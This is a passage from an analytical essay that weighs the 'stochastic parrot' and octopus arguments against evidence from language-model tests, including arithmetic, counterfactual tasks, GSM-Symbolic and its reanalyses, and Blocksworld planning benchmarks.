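The premises imply that the octopus doesn't understand, but that last step, concluding that its answers will be bad, requires a further assumption. Bender and Koller made this assumption openly, writing that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it cannot connect its utterances to the world.

Michael (2020) points out in *To Dissect an Octopus* how weak this claim is. The claim is only that there is some test the system will fail. A model could pass a thousand tests without refuting it, because the next test might be the sensitive one. Popper classed bare claims of existence as unfalsifiable for this reason. For example, failing to find a sea serpent doesn't prove that none exist.

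Michael also preserved parts of the online discussion at the conference, in which Bender and Koller emphasized different things. Bender wrote that the point was what was missing from the input of O, the octopus, and that it "isn't really whether O could fool A". Koller agreed with a commenter's restatement of the thesis as a claim about tests, and added that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that has seen only form. So by July 2020 Bender already held that the argument was not a forecast, and there was already a version of it that did make a forecast, though without a date.

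Bender and Koller were less guarded in the paper's appendix. They gave GPT-2, a base model from 2019, A's plea for help with the bear, and the five continuations they looked at did not amount to coherent advice. They then gave it the words "Three plus five equals", and none of the five continuations solved the problem. They concluded that this was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model that learns only from text. This claim is about as testable as the mimicry objection gets, because it specifies a task and a kind of system and rules out a result that anyone could recognise.

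It was also wrong, and the evidence was available before the conference took place. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown and colleagues, described GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was a base model like GPT-2, but about a hundred times larger. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, it got all the two-digit additions in the test right, about 80% of the three-digit ones, and only about 10% of the five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found 17, so the model could not have copied most of its answers from the training data. The blogger Gwern Branwen ran several of Bender and Koller's prompts through GPT-3. According to Michael, it got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave sensible-sounding advice about the bear.

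GPT-3 often failed to carry a one when doing arithmetic, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. A sceptic can answer that a model that had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake. But working column by column is already a procedure, and it gives right answers to many sums that appear nowhere in the training data.

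In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) uses the failed prediction in teaching. He cites later work by Lee and colleagues, *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, in which very small networks learned addition from strings of digits and symbols. He explains the prediction's failure by inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some explanations of its data over others. A network could in principle store the sum of each of the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, but the rule for adding is far shorter, so a learner that favours short explanations is more likely to find the rule.

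Bender could reply that producing the right digits is not the same as interpreting language in terms of arithmetic, and that "eight" means nothing to GPT-3. She may be right, but she and Koller had explained GPT-2's wrong answers by saying that it did not know what its sentences meant. If a system without understanding can easily get the sum right, a wrong answer was never good evidence that a system lacked understanding.

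A better objection to the appendix counts against both sides. Michael argues that GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, which is a different task from giving correct sums or useful advice. He gives an example from Ettinger's tests of BERT, in which the model's top guess for the blank in "A robin is not a ___" was "robin". This could reflect ignorance, but it could also reflect what people bother to write, since text contains "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk". A model may therefore have an ability that a simple prompt fails to bring out, so the trials of GPT-2 showed less than they seemed to. Michael is equally unimpressed by GPT-3's bear advice. The bear was supposed to show how B would cope with a situation that neither speaker had met before, but Branwen had to engineer the prompt, and the result resembled the National Park Service's published guidance.

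Any current chatbot can answer both prompts, but this is weak evidence because the prompts and the paper have been on the web for six years and current chatbots are not pure language models. GPT-3's arithmetic is better evidence. The coconut catapult example could still be turned into a worthwhile test if someone replaced the catapult with a device that nobody has described, and several later versions of the objection do this.

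### Behaviour as proof and behaviour as evidence

Two older thought experiments are often confused with the octopus. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in Chinese questions, and by following the rules he returns answers that a native speaker could have written, even though he understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also only follows rules about symbols, so Searle concludes that running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

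Critics replied that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and still not understand Chinese. Others suggested giving the computer a camera and a robot body. Searle answered that the camera would only send in more symbols.

Searle assumes that the room behaves perfectly, so no test of its behaviour could refute his argument. Michael considers this the crucial difference from the octopus, which is supposed to fail such a test. Bender no longer relies on the octopus failing, so her 2026 position is closer to Searle's than the 2020 paper's was.

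Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) raises the same problem without relying on anyone's sense of what it is like to understand. Suppose programmers write and store every sensible conversation of up to an hour. A machine receives a remark, finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far, and outputs the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up its replies. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, and that all the intelligence this machine exhibits belongs to its programmers.

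Block needed the machine only to be conceivable, and it is far from practical. If only ten next words were sensible at each point in a conversation, there would be 10^100 sensible conversations of a hundred words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so it isn't handling new conversations by retrieving them whole from a table.

So Block shows that good behaviour does not *guarantee* intelligence, but it could still be evidence of it. Among machines that could exist, a long run of good answers to new questions rules out plain lookup and may rule out other shallow methods. A defender of Bender can use Block to reject the inference "it answers well, so it must understand", but needs a further argument to show that answering well is irrelevant. Searle says something close to that, but only because he thinks he has already shown that no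 program is enough for understanding.

### Whether text can carry meaning

An argument of that kind is a priori, meaning that it rests on reasoning rather than observation, but it can still fail. Before the nineteenth century, a philosopher might have argued that the angles of a triangle must add up to 180 degrees, so surveyors measuring between mountain tops must find exactly that. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that Euclid's geometry must describe physical space, which was less certain than it seemed. In Bender and Koller's argument, the premise to examine is that nobody can learn from expressions alone how they relate to anything else.

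One reason to doubt it is that people choose words for their meaning, so facts about meaning affect which words appear together. Guerzhoy compares the octopus to early astronomers, who could watch lights in the sky but not visit them, yet arrived at a correct theory, partly by preferring simple explanations. He asks students how the octopus might use the tides, which it can feel, to work out which words are about tides. He then asks whether, without the tides, constants such as π could play a similar role. The digits of π that recur in messages about round things would be the same on any island.

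Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) make this more precise in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, which studies learners that see only text but can find out whether assertions such as "2 + 3 = 5" are true. Suppose that every expression in a language has a fixed value wherever it appears. The learner can then list all expressions and represent each expression *x* by the first *y* on the list for which "*x* = *y*" is true. Two expressions get the same representative exactly when they have the same value, so the learner can tell which expressions mean the same without ever seeing a value.

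This works only for languages of that kind. Merrill and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do it for certain classes of languages in which an expression's value can change with context, as the value of "*n* + 1" does when a program changes *n*. English words such as "here" and "she" depend heavily on context, and they take their results to suggest that text alone does not carry enough information to recover meaning completely. This gives Bender and Koller some support, but the limit applies to a learner that must be right about every expression in every language of the class, and people do not meet that standard either.

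A second result is more favourable to language models. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, looked at entailment, where one sentence cannot be true unless another is. They assumed that speakers try to be informative and avoid wasting words. Let *p*(*xy*) be the probability that a text consists of sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*, and *p*(*x*$) the probability that it stops after *x*. They proved that, for such speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

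*p*(*xy*) ÷ *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) ÷ *p*(*y*$)

The idea is that adding *y* ("A dog is barking") after *x* ("Two dogs are barking") tells the listener nothing new, so it is exactly as pointless as saying *y* twice. A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would therefore contain the facts about entailment, even though its training data never label them.

Real writers repeat themselves, and real models learn the probabilities imperfectly. When Merrill and a different group of colleagues tried a similar test on actual language models in 2024, it detected entailment well above chance but far from perfectly, and in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. They suggest that people often explain what they have just written by restating something it entails. The theorem's assumption about speakers was therefore wrong, but the results supported its broader suggestion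 that plain text contains evidence of entailment.

Entailment and sameness of value are relations between expressions, but Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation to something outside language. Their octopus might work out every relation among the words for things on the islands and still not know which of those things is a coconut. The formal work does undermine the stronger claim that text contains no information about meaning. It also explains how a system could succeed at arithmetic or inference without contact with the world, since success at these depends mostly on relations that text preserves.

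### Models that see images

Bender and Koller said in 2020 that a model might learn some meaning if its data paired text with something else. In her 2026 essay, Bender concedes that models trained on images and text can meet the definition of understanding in a thin sense. A model that matches the caption "a dog on a sofa" to the right photograph has linked words to something other than words. The sense is thin because the model links the caption to a photograph rather than to an intent, and because a person who reads the caption knows much more about dogs and sofas than how they look.

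Searle would not have conceded this, since for him a camera supplies only more symbols. It also conflicts with Floridi's claim that any form of AI handles only syntax. Bender's position is more open to evidence than Searle's or Floridi's, but the concession narrows it. Many widely used models now take images as well as text, and for those models she can no longer argue from form alone but has to say how much a system must connect to its words before its understanding stops being thin. She faces a similar problem with reasoning models that learn to program. Developers often run the code these models write and reward the attempts that work, which gives the models some of the information about running programs that Bender and Koller's imaginary Java model lacked.

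### The cost of forbidding nothing

Suppose Bender's reply succeeds and "stochastic parrot" is a correct description that no performance could contradict. A hospital deciding whether a model can summarise patient records then can't use the description to predict how many summaries will be wrong, because it fits whatever the model does. The same is true of "remix", which is as vague as "stitching together". Unless Bender says how large the borrowed pieces must be, even a new mathematical proof would count as a remix.

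Bender does make claims about reliability. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a 2024 lecture in which she said that correct output from a language model "is just by chance", and that one might as well ask a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is false. If two numbers from 0 to 99 are picked at random, the best fixed guess at their sum, 99, is right 1% of the time. GPT-3 added such pairs correctly every time in Brown and colleagues' test.

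She may mean that true output is only a by-product of training to match text. Even for a base model, where this description is fair, we can't infer from it how often the output will be wrong, because a by-product can be very dependable. Someone who wants to warn people against chatbots because of their errors has to cite error rates, which vary from one model to the next.

Other parts of Bender's case do not depend on a forecast. Salvaggio roughly defines a stochastic parrot as a system that writes fluently "with no informed intention" and without accountability. If a chatbot gives someone bad legal advice, there is no author who meant it and can be asked to defend it, even if the chatbot's advice is usually excellent. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also raised concerns about biased training data, which an improvement in arithmetic does not address.

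She also has a better forecasting tool than the phrase. In her February 2026 lecture, she advised people to ask of any AI product whether its input contains enough information to produce accurate output. There is little reason to think a photograph of a face contains enough information for software to detect criminality, and a fair trial could prove her wrong. The same question was harder than it looked for language models in 2020. Bender and Koller thought that text did not contain enough information for a model to learn to add three and five, but it did.

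## Versions that predict copying, or failure when a familiar problem is altered

Bender and Koller's remark about three plus five was a forecast, and a later model refuted it. Several research groups have designed experiments to test forecasts of this kind. Some checked whether a model's text consists of passages from its training data. Others altered a familiar problem so that the remembered answer was wrong, and measured how far the model's score fell. Few of these researchers set out to defend the mimicry objection, and several reached mixed conclusions. Almost all the models they tested came out before 2025, so most of these results don't describe current systems.

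### How much GPT-2 copied

If a model stitches together long pieces of its training text, a search of that text should find them. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues ran such a search in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2021), using a set of analyses they called RAVEN. They had GPT-2 and three smaller models write text, then counted how many sequences of *n* words in it also appeared in the training data. Because people also reuse phrases, they made the same count for human writing that the models had not trained on and compared the two.

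The models' text was clearly less novel than the human text in short runs of words, but as novel or more so in larger structures, such as the overall shape of a sentence. GPT-2's new text was usually grammatical, though it fairly often contradicted itself. The models sometimes copied at length, in a few cases reproducing passages of more than 1,000 words.

This refutes the version in which a model can only reassemble long stored passages. The comparison with people is less consistent across studies. Merrill, Smith and Elazar repeated the test in 2024 on Pythia, a family of openly available models, and found that for runs of more than four words, the models' text was less novel than human writing. Larger models produced less novel text than smaller ones, but much of the models' text was still new.

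However, new text is weak evidence of reasoning. Words drawn at random from a dictionary also form sequences nobody has written before, and a form letter with a new name is a new document. A sceptic can therefore fall back on the claim that models copy templates and fill in the blanks. Testing that claim requires problems on which the familiar template gives a wrong answer.

### One rule changed

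Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, wrote problems of this kind. They describe a task as a function *f_w* from an input *x* to an output, where *w* stands for the background conditions, such as the number base in arithmetic. Most tests try new inputs but keep *w* fixed. Wu and colleagues made counterfactual tasks by changing *w* while keeping the general procedure the same. They stated that a model with a general procedure should do about equally well under both conditions, while a model whose procedure fits only the usual conditions should do worse under the new ones.

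Addition in base 9 is an altered version of a familiar problem. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, so "10" means nine. In 27 + 62, the right-hand column is 7 + 2, which is nine, so it gives 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so the answer is 100. (In base 10, this is 25 + 56 = 81.) Someone who recites the base-10 sum will say 89, which isn't a base-9 number because it contains the digit 9.

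Wu and colleagues tried 11 tasks on four models. These are some of GPT-4's scores when they asked it to think step by step:

| Task | What changed | Usual version (%) | Altered version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Working out what a Python program prints | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |
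| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | The rule for one attribute is reversed | 100.0 | 61.0 |

Guessing would give 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability left there, but it kept most of its ability in logic. The other models often did worse. An early 2023 version of Claude fell from 98.7% in base 10 to 0.9% in base 9.

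A model might fail these tasks because it misread the instruction and kept working in base 10. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier check, such as asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so misreading explains little of its drop. Claude got only 47.5%, which makes its near-zero score on addition harder to interpret.

One objection is that the result is trivial because rare conventions are harder for any learner. Wu and colleagues agree that it resembles the usual gap between practised and unpractised material, but reply that a learner that had acquired the concept of addition should be able to apply it in a new base. They also concede that they could not make the two versions exactly equal in difficulty, since sums in base 9, for example, have slightly more digits on average. By that reasoning, base 8 should be harder still, but GPT-4 scored 60.2% in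 base 8 and 74.0% in base 16. Familiarity fits this pattern better than difficulty does, because programmers use both of these bases and hardly anyone uses base 9.

So part of GPT-4's skill at addition depended on the usual conditions, but it may also have had a general procedure. When Wu and colleagues put sixteen worked examples in the prompt, its score rose to 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. Reciting cannot explain this, because a base-10 answer is also correct in base 9 only if neither column adds up to nine or more, which is true of about a quarter of pairs of two-digit numbers. A model that scores 88.4% must be carrying at nine most of the time, even if it needed examples to do so.

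Wu and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. They write that reasoning and reciting are "not a dichotomy" and can coexist, and they note that GPT-4 tended to do better on the altered version of a problem when it did better on the usual one. They doubted that better prompts would completely close the gap between the two versions. Putting sixteen examples in the prompt closed it in base 8 but left a gap of about eleven points in base 9.

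### Accuracy that follows the probability of the answer

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted language models' weaknesses from the task they are trained to do, which is to predict web text (autoregression). They compare this to a method in biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and need to find them again, so a biologist would expect them to have better spatial memory than related birds that store fewer, and they do. Because language models are trained to predict text, McCoy and colleagues expected their accuracy to depend on probability even in tasks with a single right answer, where probability should be irrelevant. They expected models to do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely too.

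The reasoning behind the second prediction is Bayesian, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Suppose a model has to decode a message. For each candidate answer,

*P*(answer | message) ∝ *P*(message | answer) × *P*(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well the candidate fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable it is as English. If the model's imperfect decoding favours a correct but odd string of words over a fluent rival by 9 to 1, and the rival is 100 times as probable as English, the product favours the rival by 100 to 9. If the decoding were perfect, the rival would not fit the message at all, and its fluency would not matter. The effect should therefore appear only where the decoding is uncertain.

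McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13 places, which is common online. With a shift of 12, which is more than 100 times rarer on the web, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Across many messages, it got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words. When the task was to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

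This claim is more modest than the claim that models don't reason. It would be proved wrong if a model made mistakes on such a task but made them equally often whatever the probability of the answer. GPT-4's results matched the prediction McCoy and colleagues made, but they don't show that GPT-4 lacked a procedure for decoding. Nobody can recite the decoded form of a random string of words, so even 13% accuracy requires a procedure. A system that decoded letter by letter and then adjusted the result towards normal English, like a phone's autocorrect, would produce the same pattern.

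McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated the test on OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). o1 was still more accurate when the answer was more probable. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The task's rarity mostly stopped mattering. On five pairs of tasks, such as forming acronyms from the first letters of words or from the second letters, o1 did about as well on the rare version as on the common one. Earlier models had shown large gaps on at least some of these pairs. The rare versions closely resemble Wu and colleagues' counterfactual tasks, so this is also some evidence that training for reasoning shrinks the gap they found.

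McCoy and colleagues suspected that o1 was scoring too high for a gap to show, so they made two of the tasks harder, using lists to sort in which every word began with "i" and ciphers with less likely answers. On these, o1 again did better on the common version than on the rare one. The harder tasks could have shown no gap, so this wasn't an ad hoc revision. But a critic can't keep answering perfect scores with harder tests indefinitely, and at some point needs to say how hard a test has to be.

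They also counted the tokens o1 used before answering, since a task can be harder for the model without lowering its accuracy. o1 scored 100% on common acronyms and 99.9% on rare ones, but used far more tokens on the rare ones. It also used far more tokens on rare ciphers than on common ones. On the other three pairs the counts were nearly identical, so this evidence is mixed too.

The version of o1 tested dates from September 2024. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* restated the general claim in March 2025 but still illustrated it with GPT-4's scores of 51% and 13%. These results therefore don't show whether a reasoning model from 2026 has the same weakness, which would be easy to test.

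### School problems with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) make the boldest claim in this group. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they hypothesize that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate steps from their training data. They worked with GSM8K, a popular set of over 8,000 school mathematics problems that has been online since 2021 and may well be in many models' training data. They turned 100 of its problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. A model that follows the logic of a problem should do as well on the new versions as on the original.

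They tested 25 models, and also tried harder versions with extra clauses that affect the answer, and versions with one added clause that doesn't. These are the scores of five of the models, in percent:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two further clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
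| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that all models perform worse when names and numbers change. GPT-4o's score fell by a tenth of a point, and Llama3-8B-instruct and o1-mini did slightly better on the new problems. For the strongest models of 2024, then, the prediction about names and numbers had already failed or nearly failed when the paper appeared.

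Critics asked whether the weaker models' drops were real. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, by Desi Ivanova and two colleagues in ICLR Blogposts, makes the main statistical objection. If a model has an 88% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its score will typically vary by √(100 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 3.2 points, through luck alone. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, a drop of 5.9 points, which is less than twice that. Taking each model separately, Ivanova and colleagues found that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did significantly better. When they compared groups of models, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

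They also noticed that the new problems had larger numbers. In the template the paper uses as its example, the original problem is about 62 toys, but the template draws the total between 100 and 500, so it can never produce the original. For that template, they estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all the arithmetic correctly from 86.6% to 82.1%. That is most of the drop the model showed overall, though the estimate covers only one of a hundred templates.

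In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner who can solve a problem should solve it every time when only the names change, so any variation is a bad sign. Gemma2-9B did not meet this standard. Mirzadeh and colleagues are right that a new name adds no arithmetic, which removes one of Ivanova's explanations. But their standard does not allow for slips. They admit in a footnote that people vary too, though they say they believe the variation is extremely small.

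Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined 20 of the open models. They compared each original problem with its own variants, which is a better method because it allows for some problems being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change. The numbers in the new problems were larger overall, and when Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

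Długosz and colleagues then varied the form of the worked examples in the prompt to find the cause of each model's drop. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, so its errors were probably in calculation. Gemma-2B's drop disappeared when the examples first listed the quantities in the problem, which suggests that it had been confusing what each number referred to. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they could find was that the models were replicating patterns learnt in training.

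The Apple data support the mimicry account for Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the individual calculations in its answers and found 98.9% correct on the original problems and 98.3% on the new ones. Over a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but the model's accuracy fell by eight. So for at least one model, mimicry is still the best available explanation of this particular drop.

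Neither reanalysis shows that the other drops were zero. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of three or four points could easily go undetected. The critics did show that a drop can have several causes, and that the paper was too quick to infer a lack of reasoning from a lower score. The 2026 reanalysis covered only small, old models, so it provides little evidence about current ones.

### Clauses that should make no difference

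The statistical objections don't apply to the last column of the table. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse when a problem included an irrelevant clause, and they called this the most interesting result for the debate. In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

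Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models had learnt from their training data that every number in a problem should be used. They put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause, but this barely helped several models. It helped some of the weaker models a good deal, which the researchers found notable but did not explain.

A more charitable explanation is that people rarely mention small kiwis for no reason, so a reader may assume the speaker wants them left out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, tested this. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones. They then had GPT-5.5, a model from another company, check whether the added clauses were truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On the full set, scores fell about as much as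 in the original study. On the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, within the margin of error.

GPT-4o is the most informative case because it is the model that lost 32 points in Apple's test. If it loses almost nothing without the doubtful clauses, the earlier loss was due partly to the problems and not only to the model.

But the filter may have removed too much. If the same kind of irrelevant clause distracts many language models, a model used to judge relevance may label exactly those clauses ambiguous. One rejected clause was that some goods had been on sale for €12 each the month before. A similar problem in Apple's set is about what Liam should pay *now* for his school supplies, and includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. It's hard to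 call that a reasonable reading, since the question is about the current price. A second model that did the same sorting accepted 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two models often accepted different ones. The drop was indistinguishable from zero on that larger selection too, which makes the result more convincing. Using human judges and testing on Apple's original problems would strengthen it further.

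### What the researchers had committed to

Two of these predictions failed. GPT-2 did more than reassemble long passages, and GPT-4o performed about as well when problems had new names and numbers. Two others held in a weaker form. Changing a rule made the models of 2023 much less accurate, but examples in the prompt recovered much of the loss, and o1 later handled rare versions of several tasks about as well as common ones until the tasks got harder. o1 was more accurate than earlier models, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered the accuracy of every model tested in 2024, but the 2026 rerun gives good reason to doubt that this result measured reasoning.

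None of the groups said in advance how large an effect would have to be. The copying study came closest, because it used human writing as a baseline, which did not depend on the outcome. Wu and colleagues expected "comparable" scores from a model with a general procedure, but did not say whether 90% and 98% would count as comparable. McCoy and colleagues predicted only a direction. That prediction could fail, but with enough questions, a gap of one point would confirm it, even though a gap that small would be unimportant. Mirzadeh and colleagues specified their standard for a true reasoner, perfect performance, only after the criticism.

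The lack of a threshold matters most when someone uses these studies to support a general verdict on language models. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that altered problems have given strong evidence that language models lack robust competence in many tasks. Most of his examples are older models, such as GPT-4, which scored 65% on published physics questions but 26% on freshly generated ones. He adds that changing the numbers may not rule out contamination, because a model can also learn the form and structure of the questions. That is quite possible, but then a low score on an altered problem counts against the model while a high score may not count in its favour. To avoid this, Fodor would have to describe a problem with a new structure as well as new numbers, and say what score on it would change his mind.

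## Versions that predict failure on new or longer problems

Fodor's worry was that a model can learn the form of a question as well as its numbers. Making the problem longer is one way to address this. Someone who learned long multiplication on three-digit numbers can also multiply five-digit ones, slowly and with a few mistakes, because the procedure is the same. A system that only matches stored examples should fail when a problem needs more steps than the examples had, or a kind of step they didn't include.

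The prediction that language models will fail on longer problems is easy to test, since a computer can generate such problems and check the answers. The results are harder to interpret because people also make more mistakes on longer problems, so a critic has to say which failures would distinguish a mimic from a reasoner who sometimes makes mistakes.

### Matching fragments of a solution

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed a specific mechanism for mimicry. They suggested that transformers, the kind of network behind almost all language models, solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of the calculation to pieces from their training data, without learning the rules that connect them. To test this, they represented each calculation as a graph, with a point for every intermediate result and an arrow to each later result that uses it. For example, working out 7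 × 49 by hand goes through 7 × 9 = 63, a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry, 7 × 4 = 28, 28 + 6 = 34, and finally 343. Bigger numbers give deeper and wider graphs. A model that matches pieces should do well when its training data contain the right pieces, and fail on graphs larger than any it was trained on.

GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, but its accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. To test whether the problem was too few examples, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. GPT-3 became almost perfect at new problems of the sizes it had practised, but did badly on larger ones. Training it on the full written working didn't change this, and neither did continuing to train it long after its scores had levelled off.

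They also found more direct signs of matching. The partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in the training data more often than those behind wrong ones. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size of problem missing from the training data, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working that contained at least one error, which suggests that it often didn't derive the answer from that working.

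*Faith and Fate* also argues that errors build up over many steps. If each of *n* steps fails independently with probability ε, and a wrong step seldom leads back to the right answer, the chance of a correct result is roughly (1 − ε)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, that is 90% for ten steps, 37% for a hundred and under 1% for five hundred. But this holds for anything that makes occasional mistakes, including an accountant who never checks her sums, and Dziri and colleagues acknowledge this when they extend the argument to any high-performing "estimator". The argument therefore gives a reason to expect long calculations to go wrong even if the mimicry objection is false. Only the paper's hypothesis about fragments is a version of that objection.

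GPT-4's score on three-digit multiplication is now out of date. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get over 90% of these problems right without writing any steps, though five-digit problems are still too hard for the best models to solve that way. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) multiplies the total number of digits in a problem by the number of non-zero digits, and finds that accuracy is often close to zero when the result is above 100. For two five-digit numbers without zeros, it is exactly 100. Models can now multiply longer numbers, but their accuracy still falls steeply as problems get larger. These results don't settle whether the models match fragments, because Dziri's test depended on knowing which problem sizes a model had been trained on, and outsiders don't know that for current models.

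### Block-stacking in disguise

A problem can also be new to a model because its words are unfamiliar. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has tested this with *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning problems that they offered as a "useful marker of progress". Many of the problems are from Blocksworld, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same problems but changes the words, so that picking up a block, for example, is called "attacking" it. An ordinary planning program follows the formal rules, so the new names don't affect it. The group held that standard language models work by approximate retrieval. If so, a model that relies on retrieving text about stacking blocks should fail without the usual words.

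Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported that the best of ten standard models solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but all ten solved less than 5% of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues reasoned that a model able to chain operations could use a key to translate the disguised words back, then solve the problem. When they gave GPT-4 the key, its score rose only to 10%.

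They then tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier:

| Problems | Best standard model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Disguised with other words | under 5% | 52.8% |
| Disguised with random strings | 0% | 37.3% |
| Plain, 6 to 20 blocks | not given | 23.6% |

The random strings checked for contamination, because the original disguise had been public for two years. The lower score suggests familiarity may have helped a little, although the researchers also changed the prompt format. A model that depended on familiar words should have scored close to zero, as earlier models had. The result wasn't limited to blocks. In the follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 94% of the problems in another planning domain and 52% when they were disguised.

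Still, o1 did poorly on longer plans and on goals that no plan could reach. It recognised 27% of these goals as impossible and produced a complete, necessarily wrong plan for 54%. Valmeekam and colleagues added that o1 cost about $42 per hundred problems, while a standard planning program solved every one in about a quarter of a second, with a guarantee of correctness. This comparison matters to anyone choosing a planner, but it has no bearing on whether o1 was retrieving its answers.

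Some later models have done much better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of 97% for Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, on four PlanBench sets that include Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4, also working alone, did much worse.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran the hardest test so far in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of over a thousand steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The last row of the table shows the results of a conventional planner that won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

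| Solver | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that, even with random names, it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, such as a warehouse puzzle about pushing boxes. But recognition explains little of its success, because on the four domains it never recognised, it solved 134 problems with random names, compared with 141 with normal ones. Its results still vary between domains, and in one about planetary rovers it solved 16 problems to the planner's 31. The planners were also limited to 30 minutes and modest memory for each problem, while the models used far more computing power.

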